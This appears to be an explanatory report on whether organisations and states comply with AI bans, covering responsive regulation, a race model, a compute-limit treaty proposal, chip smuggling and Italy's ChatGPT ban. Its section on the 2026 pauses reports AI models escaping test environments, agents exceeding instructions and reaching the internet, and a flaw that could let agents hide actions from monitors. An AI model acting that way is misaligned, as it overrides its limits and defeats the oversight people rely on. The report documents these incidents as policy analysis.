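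In the studies that Ishwardat and colleagues reviewed, social norms, considered motives and knowledge of the rules generally did more to improve compliance than factors such as staff numbers or fear of punishment. If this holds for AI, explaining a ban clearly may improve compliance more than raising the fine.

### Responsive regulation

Organisations break rules for different reasons, so a single response will suit only some of them. Responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* in 1992, combines persuasion with sanctions. The regulator starts with advice and warnings and moves to penalties and court action if the organisation resists. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, pictures these measures as a pyramid, with the cheapest and most frequently used at the bottom. The severe measures at the top matter even when rarely used, because companies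 cooperate more readily when they know the regulator can escalate. Braithwaite also wants third parties involved, since he expects a regulator that deals only with businesses to fall under their influence.

Under Article 99, authorities could apply this approach to the AI Act's bans. They may issue warnings as well as fines, and when setting a fine they consider whether the company reported itself and tried to limit the harm. A company that misread the definition of emotion recognition might receive a warning, while one that hid a system from inspectors would face a fine near the maximum.

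A calculating company can exploit this leniency. If the first detected breach brings only a warning, the company loses nothing by breaking the ban until inspectors catch it. With a 5% chance of detection each year, catching it takes 20 years on average. Starting with persuasion is therefore safest where inspections are frequent and a single breach does limited harm. It suits a ban on workplace software better than a ban on a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time the ban is broken.

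Escalation can also backfire with well-meaning organisations. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), those that know the rules poorly are likely to experience it as threatening or even bullying. Simpson and colleagues speculate that, beyond some point, more regulatory action may provoke defiance. The evidence for the approach as a whole is indirect. Schell-Busey and colleagues link their findings to it, but they found a small average effect from combined measures, which does not show that the order of the measures matters.

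### When organisations give up too much

The same calculation that leads a company to breach a ban can also lead it to over-comply. Suppose the company with the €700 million maximum fine has a harmless feature that earns €2 million a year, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that a regulator will classify it as banned and impose the full fine. The expected fine is €7 million, so the company drops the feature, although it is probably lawful. A fine that fails to stop a breach worth €50 million can therefore still make a company withdraw a legitimate service worth €2 million.

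Over-compliance is most likely where the ban's scope is vague, the penalty is severe and the doubtful activity earns the company little. The activity may be worth much more to the public, but the company does not count benefits that go to others. Individual staff also have reason to be overcautious, because a compliance officer may lose their job over a fine, while nobody notices a useful product that never appeared. Technical limits can also cause over-compliance, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

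Stricter enforcement can increase both compliance and over-compliance, in which organisations also avoid lawful uses. Clearer definitions and rulings that a company can obtain in advance are better remedies for over-compliance, because they reduce the legal risk of lawful uses without reducing that of forbidden ones. It is unknown how common over-compliance with AI bans is, because counts of breaches don't include it.

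### Forecasting compliance before a ban passes

Lawmakers can estimate compliance before they vote. The Dutch justice ministry helped develop a checklist for this, the Table of Eleven, on which Parker and Nielsen based their questions. Its designers advise assessing one target group and one specific obligation at a time. The method below adds numbers to that approach.

A hypothetical country plans to ban software that infers call-centre workers' emotions from their voices. All figures here are assumptions. The country has 400 companies with call centres, and 100 of them use the software. The forecast is the share of those 100 that will have stopped using the software a year after the ban takes effect.

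An estimate of compliance with a ban can start from a **reference class**, a set of similar past cases. If, for example, between 60% and 90% of users stopped within a year of several earlier bans on workplace monitoring, that would be the starting range. Real figures of this kind are scarce. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that nobody routinely collects data on compliance across companies. The starting range should therefore be wide.

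An estimate of compliance should account for the chance of detection and the gain from breaking the ban. Inspectors will visit 10% of the companies each year and are expected to recognise the software in 60% of the places that use it. The fine is €1 million, so the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.6 × €1 million = €60,000 a year. The software is worth €150,000 a year to each of the 30 largest users and €40,000 to each of the other 70, so breaking the ban is profitable only for the 30 largest. If half of all users would obey regardless of profit, 15 of those 30 will break it. Another 10 of the smaller users do not know that their software infers emotions and will keep using it by mistake. That leaves 75 of the 100 companies obeying the ban.

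Before the vote, the ministry runs a pilot audit. It finds 20 companies that admit in confidence to using the software, mixes them with companies that do not use it, and sends in inspectors who do not know which is which. The inspectors recognise the software in only six of the 20, or 30%. At that rate the expected fine is €30,000, less than the software is worth even to the smaller users. Half of the 60 smaller users that know what they have will now break the ban as well, and compliance falls to 45%.

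**The estimate should be a range.** Smaller users stop profiting from breaking the ban when the detection rate reaches 40%, where the expected fine equals their gain of €40,000. The pilot covered only 20 companies, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and the ministry cannot be sure whether it is above or below 40%. The share of companies that would obey regardless of profit is also a guess. The table shows how much these two uncertainties affect the estimate.

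| Share that would obey regardless of profit (assumed) | Compliance if inspectors detect more than 40% of users | Compliance if they detect less than 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 45% |
| 70% | 81% | 63% |

A reasonable published forecast might be 45% to 80%. The 27% figure requires two pessimistic assumptions to both be true, and 90%, the top of the reference class, looks unlikely if this software is easier to hide than the tools in the earlier bans. The pilot may also overstate how good the inspectors are, because companies that volunteer for a test have no reason to hide anything.

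Official records would not reveal low compliance. At 45% compliance, 55 companies would be breaking the ban, but inspectors would catch only about two of them a year (55 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.65). If the detection rate really is 30%, doubling inspections from 40 to 80 a year would raise the expected fine to €60,000 and bring compliance back to 75%. The 15 large users that put profit first would still break the ban, because deterring them at that rate of inspection would take a fine of more than €2.5 million.

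## Would developers and governments obey a ban on building more capable AI?

No government has banned the development of more capable general-purpose AI, so nobody can measure how well developers would obey such a ban. Indirect evidence comes from how well AI companies have kept their own promises, what a company or state would gain by cheating, how easily others could detect it, and how states have behaved under arms control treaties.

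### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. In a progress report a few months later, OpenAI said it had kept its promise to join a body for shared safety standards by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

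A company that had excellent security but kept it secret would also score zero, so these figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company gives up far less by publishing reports and joining a forum than by stopping work, so even a high score is weak evidence that it would obey a halt.

Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards was the promise closest to a halt, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped it and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when its revised safety framework left open releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. OpenAI still says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently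 safeguard, but it decides for itself when to do so.

Neither change broke a binding rule, but both made the companies' restraint depend on what rivals do. A ban that also bound those rivals would remove much of this reason to keep building, so the retreat from one-sided promises is weak evidence of whether the companies would obey a common rule. It does suggest that they would watch closely for signs of others cheating.

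### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

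OpenAI let individual workloads restart once they met new controls on isolation, internet access and monitoring. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covered. Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say in its August announcement how much evidence would be enough.

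A second pause began around 20 September, and reports differ on what triggered it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that further safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

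This pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

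In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself set the condition for restarting and judged that it had met it, then told the public three weeks later.

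Anthropic's summer pauses were also partial. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, with software in place to detect attempts to escape a test environment. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better detection software.

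In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. No incident prompted the delay, which was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

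The pauses are good evidence that developers can stop particular kinds of work quickly, even to their own disadvantage, but poor evidence of whether they would comply with a ban, because each company chose what to stop and for how long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after its September pause ended, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A halt lasting years would test the companies much harder.

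The same disclosures show that a developer that intended to obey a ban could still breach it, through a misconfigured training run or an unmonitored agent. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach models to hide what they are thinking. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

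### Why parties that want a halt may still race

Two developers or two states, A and B, can both prefer a joint halt to a race and still end up racing. Each cell in the table below gives the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

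If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by halting and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted.

Verification, meaning checks by outsiders or by the other side, changes the payoffs. Suppose that inspectors discover secret work with probability d, and that the other side then resumes as well, leaving both with 1. Cheating on a partner that halts is now worth

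4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than 3 once d exceeds one third. With d at 60%, the table becomes:

| | B halts | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| **A cheats** | 2.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by halting if B halts, but A still does best by cheating if it expects B to cheat, since 1 is more than 0.6. Verification makes a common halt stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the parties will reach one. Each party also has to trust the inspections enough to expect the other to halt.

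The more getting ahead alone is worth, the more cheating inspectors have to catch. If it were worth 10 points instead of 4, they would have to catch 78% of cheating. Sanctions lower the detection rate needed, as in the deterrence formula for companies. With the original prize of 4, a sanction that takes 2 points from a discovered cheat lowers the rate from 33% to 20%.

Beliefs about the danger matter as much as inspections. Suppose a party thinks that continuing alone carries a 10% chance of human extinction. If it rates extinction at 0, no worse than losing the race, continuing is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and it still prefers that to a common halt. If it rates extinction at −20, continuing is worth only 3.6 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, and it prefers a common halt even without inspectors.

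*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between AI teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. The model doesn't include inspectors or a common halt, but the last result suggests that inspectors should confirm that a party has stopped without revealing how far it had got.

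Company leaders have recently spoken as if the first table described their situation. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree not to exceed a shared capability limit until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). No company has agreed to such a limit, and companies give up nothing by supporting one until it becomes binding.

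Slowing down together is also different from stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason applies only to a halt that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The answer matters for compliance because verification can reassure a developer that would stop if others did, but a developer that prefers to continue regardless will obey only if the punishment would outweigh the gains from continuing.

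### What the most detailed proposal would require

In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would govern the agreement through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. The researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

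The agreement's central limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

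A limit on computing is much easier to check than a limit on capability, because inspectors can count chips. One measure Pachocki suggests for his common limit is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But companies test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining, as Exame points out. A chip count avoids both problems, although it is a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

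To enforce the training limit, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing AI chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers, and would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether owners were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking.

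A rough calculation supports the size of the exemption. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule with exempt chips, but could not easily break the outright prohibition.

The agreement would also restrict research that could make AI more capable with the same computing power, or that could undermine verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

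The coalition would respond to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The halt would last until conditions such as a long record of successful alignment research were met, which could take decades.

### How fast a limit on computing erodes

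A fixed limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of 3 times fewer each year. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP takes 10^24 / r^t after t years. It reaches 10^22, below which nobody monitors training, when r^t = 100, or

t = ln 100 / ln r.

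At 3 times a year, this takes 4.2 years. At 6 times, it takes 2.6.

The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or annual factors of about 5.3 to 1.8. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the agreement. Its last column gives the time until a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. The exemption for small groups of chips would then have to end to keep the same protection.

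| Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Years until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (if research limits work well, assumed) | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 1.8 (slow end of the estimate) | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 3 (central figure) | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 5.3 (fast end of the estimate) | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 (faster than the estimate) | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Even this range may overstate progress for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, better algorithms would erode the limits more slowly at the scale where monitoring stops.

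Other evidence suggests faster erosion. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in computing. Another such jump would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. AI may also speed up its own improvement. According to UNN, a METR study in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That result is not specific to algorithms, but if algorithms did improve twice as fast, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9, and the fall to 10^22 would take 2.1 years.

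This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The coalition could also lower its limits each year, but monitoring would eventually have to reach consumer computers, which they think may be impossible and would be wrong anyway. The agreement's durability therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but a researcher can think of a better algorithm without leaving any physical trace. Testing the algorithm at scale still takes chips, so inspectors may notice it then.

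Models trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 were not catastrophically dangerous, so the limits contain a safety margin. Erosion below 10^22 FLOP would therefore not mean that anyone could build superintelligence at home. Nobody knows how large the margin is, and it shrinks every year.

### Could anyone find a secret project?

US export controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of this range is evidence that the authorities could see little of the smuggling.

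A forbidden training run would need few of those chips. On the same assumptions as before, about 320 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in three months. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, used 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would need about 450 kilowatts and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. If the smuggled chips were as powerful as H100s, 140,000 would be enough for more than 400 such clusters. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide from satellites and electricity suppliers. The largest projects are therefore more likely to be detected than those near the legal limit.

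The export controls are an imperfect guide because China's government has no duty to enforce them. Under the draft agreement, it would help find the chips, though both it and the US government might hide some. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other, so they reject a system that relies on owners to register their chips. They also reject the argument that new chips will soon outnumber old ones and make the old ones irrelevant, since the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but could appear as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean for their power.

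In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about monitoring large AI projects. They describe six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Anyone breaking an agreement would have to defeat several of these at once. But developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies, so the assessment is about what states could eventually verify.

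A secret project may be easier to detect through its staff than through its hardware. Suppose it employs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. A state would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked, so the true chance per person could be far below 1%. A secret project will also need fewer people if AI systems take over more of the research.

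### Precedents from arms control

States have obeyed intrusive limits on weapons, and some have cheated for years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was among its first members but ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspections, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

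Inspections work less well when a state chooses what inspectors see. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities it declared. They discovered its large secret uranium enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, but investigators from the treaty's organisation had already blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks carried out after Syria joined.

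These cases support the draft agreement's requirement to search for undeclared chips. They probably overstate compliance, since undiscovered cheating is missing from the record. Compliance could also be worse for AI than for most weapons, because the chips and skills needed to build a forbidden model are the same ones that companies use to make lawful products. Nerve gas, by contrast, has no large civilian market.

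### Disputes over feasibility

The most immediate obstacle to a halt is that, as Scher and colleagues concede, neither the United States nor China was worried enough as of mid-2025 to agree to one. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. Much depends on this prediction about leaders' beliefs, because in the race model a government has a reason to cheat if it sees superintelligence mainly as a prize, but little reason if it expects superintelligence to kill everybody.

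They propose starting with smaller steps, such as measures to build confidence and share information, and moving towards the full agreement as support grows. Amodei opposes a halt but welcomes one such step, US plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither country has to give anything up for a hotline, so it can show that the two governments are willing to talk, but not whether either would stop building more capable AI.

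Waiting for more support makes a ban harder to verify, because chips spread to more owners and algorithms improve. If, before a ban starts, developers train a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues also worry that a limit on training could become less useful because newer methods improve results by giving a model more computing power while it answers.

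Another objection is that the agreement is too lenient because it lets the chips continue to exist. A government that openly left the agreement would already have the chips it needed, and others might have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because their agreement lets people keep using existing AI, which they hope will make governments more willing to sign. They rely on strong verification and on the coalition's willingness to enforce the rules against a country that leaves.

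## What side effects have bans on AI tools had?

Italy's order against ChatGPT led OpenAI to block the service there from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The order is unusually useful for measuring side effects because it was unexpected, concerned privacy rather than the economy, and applied in only one country, so researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours. They have studied programmers, share prices, financial analysts and social media posts. Later evidence has not supported an early estimate that programmers' output fell by half.

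### Difference-in-differences

Comparing Italy before and during the ban would be misleading if something else changed in the same weeks. Researchers therefore subtract the change in a similar group that the ban did not affect. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy during − Italy before) − (France during − France before).

Suppose 24% of Italian programmers publish some work on a typical day before the ban and 21% during it, while the French figure falls from 25% to 20%. The estimated effect of the ban is (21 − 24) − (20 − 25) = +2 percentage points. The effect is positive even though Italian activity fell, because the estimate is based on the assumption that the Italian figure would have dropped by five points without the ban, as the French figure did.

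The method therefore works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the ban, though they can start at different levels. A holiday or a new law that affects only one group will look like an effect of the ban. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before the ban, and they can run a placebo test on an outcome that the ban should not affect.

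*Beyond Code* (2025) compares the weekly activity of Italian programmers with that of programmers in France or Portugal. It cautions that different mixes of users can bias the estimate of the ban's effect even when national totals look similar. It also estimates the effect of ChatGPT's return separately, which is a useful check because a change caused by the ban should usually fade or reverse once the ban ends.

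### The 50% fall in programmers' output

GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, keeps a time-stamped public log of its users' activity. Three weeks into Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this log in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* to compare the output of 1,786 users in Italy with that of 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

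"Output" here meant releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the average daily chance of a release was 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, or 50%. About 960 of these users were in Italy, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days (960 × 2 × 0.012). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 9% to about 91%.

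Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. Only one of the eight estimates for those two days was significant. If the ban had no effect and the eight estimates were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. This is only a rough guide because the measures overlap. It counts in the result's favor that releases were the researchers' preferred measure, but the result is still fragile.

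A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Its new main measure counts a user as active on a day if they add code, publish a release, close an issue (a reported bug or task) or close a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

| | April 2023 version | March 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
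| Users | 8,193 | 36,374 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any of four kinds of productive activity |
| How users are grouped | With or without an organisational affiliation | Account opened before 2017, or since |
| Main result, first two working days | Releases down about 50% among affiliated users | Activity up about 10% among newer accounts, no clear change among older ones |
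| Change in the daily chance of a release | −1.2 percentage points (affiliated users) | −0.17 points (all users), not statistically significant |

Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the new estimates for releases confirm the old ones. Both point in the same direction, but the new estimate is only a seventh as large. Part of the gap could come from the sample, since the new figures do not separate out affiliated users. Even so, 50% is no longer the right figure to cite as the finding, because it described one rare event in one group over two days and the researchers no longer rely on it. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, a summary from Monash University, where both work, gives only the newer result. Kreitmeir and Raschky revised the paper again in June 2024, and its catalogue entry lists it as a working paper rather than a journal article.

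### Did the ban make novices more productive?

In the newer study, the daily chance of activity among less experienced users rose by 2.4 percentage points, about a tenth of its average level. These users also had more pull requests accepted, which the researchers treat as a sign of quality. The increase in activity was smaller over the first four working days, about 8%. The study classes users as less experienced if their accounts date from 2017 or later, so the group could include experienced developers with newer accounts.

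Experienced users' overall activity fell by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so a relative change of 6% or 7% in either direction remains possible. Over four days, their daily chance of closing an issue fell by 0.4 points from an average of 2%, a drop of about a fifth. This fits the idea that skilled programmers used ChatGPT mainly for debugging.

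Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing novices down with faulty code. They cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. They had no data on who used it, so they could not test either explanation.

The increase itself is also open to doubt, because most of it comes from a fall outside Italy. In the first two working days, the chance that a newer account was active fell by 1.9 percentage points in the comparison countries and rose by only 0.5 in Italy. Over four days it fell in both, by 2.2 points in the comparison countries and 0.4 in Italy.

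Those days were the start of Holy Week. Schools in Spain and Austria were already on holiday, while most Italian schools stayed open until the Wednesday. If students and parents outside Italy took time off, Italians would have worked more than them even without the ban, and in a difference-in-differences analysis this would be mistaken for an effect of the ban. The researchers found no sign that trends diverged beforehand, but they looked only at the previous week, which could not reveal a holiday effect. Their placebo test used two actions that ChatGPT doesn't help with, creating a wiki page and making a project public. Both are so rare that the test would probably miss a 10% change.

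The result is also weaker in a comparison of users working on the same projects. There, the rise in novices' overall activity was not statistically significant, while experienced users' activity fell by about 23% over four days.

The size of the increase is also surprising. If 30% of the less experienced Italians had been using ChatGPT and a third of those found a way round the block, only 20% would have lost the tool. Their activity would have to rise by half to lift the group's average by 10%, which seems unlikely to result from losing a chatbot for two days. The safest reading is that programmers' activity did not collapse, since a fall close to 50% would show up in the raw Italian figures, which hardly changed.

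### Workarounds

Some side effects of Italy's ban came from people trying to get around it. In both versions of their study, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. They compared Italy with a combination of other EU countries whose earlier figures had moved with Italy's. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale of relative interest, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of bridges, hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% that week, though ordinary Tor connections showed no clear change.

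Some people who searched for a VPN may never have used one, and the Tor figures do not show what people did once connected. Many employers forbid such tools on their networks, so evasion was probably easier at home than at work. Evasion dilutes every estimate of the ban's effects, because some of the Italians researchers count as cut off still had access.

Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, found the same behaviour on the social network X. They collected 15,005 posts in Italian that mentioned ChatGPT and a related word such as "privacy", "ban" or "VPN". Of the 750 posts they read closely, 17 explained how to get round the block, 14 came from people who said they were using a VPN, and 11 advertised other chatbots. Some posts warned that insecure VPN services could expose users' data, in which case the order would have moved the privacy risk to other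 companies instead of removing it.

Opinion on X turned against the ban. Software classed 34% of posts as negative in the week before it, 61% during it and 36% in the week after. Of the 750 posts, 100 argued against the ban and 52 argued for it. Critics called it undemocratic, feared that Italy would fall behind, or thought that other companies had already taken their data. But the most common single argument, made in 28 posts, supported the ban out of concern about privacy and security.

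The study has no comparison group, and the ban changed who was posting as well as what they felt. There were 643 posts in the week before the ban and 12,942 during it. A negative post might also be an attack on OpenAI rather than on the ban. The study is good evidence that the ban angered many people who post on X, but it does not show how many Italians evaded the ban or what the wider public thought.

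### Use in countries without access

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used software to look for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are scientific papers posted online before peer review. The software was trained to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

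Demand for ChatGPT may be stronger in the countries where OpenAI restricted access, since many scientists there write in a second language. If so, use might have been even higher without the restriction. To allow for this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where access was restricted. Papers with signs of ChatGPT use drew more views and downloads, but were not cited more or published in better journals.

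This comparison between countries covers only one point in time, so it cannot show how much use the restriction prevented. When Chinese and German scientists wrote a paper together, the German side may also have polished the abstract. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that many motivated people keep using a cheap online tool when it is blocked by location. These restrictions had been in place since ChatGPT's launch, so users had nine months to find workarounds, compared with four weeks in Italy.

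### Share prices and financial analysts

The estimates for Italian companies look more dramatic. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms by industry, size and profitability with 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and the United Kingdom. It then compared the industries ChatGPT could most readily assist, information and professional services, with the rest, leaving out finance. During the ban, firms in those two industries did 8.7 percentage points worse in Italy than the comparison predicted.

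As with the programmers, much of the gap came from changes abroad. Exposed firms outside Italy did 4.7 points better than other firms, while those in Italy did about 4 points worse. Newer Italian firms also lagged by 6.8 points and smaller ones by 7.1. Bertomeu and colleagues infer that the ban protected established companies by removing a cheap tool that had helped their rivals compete.

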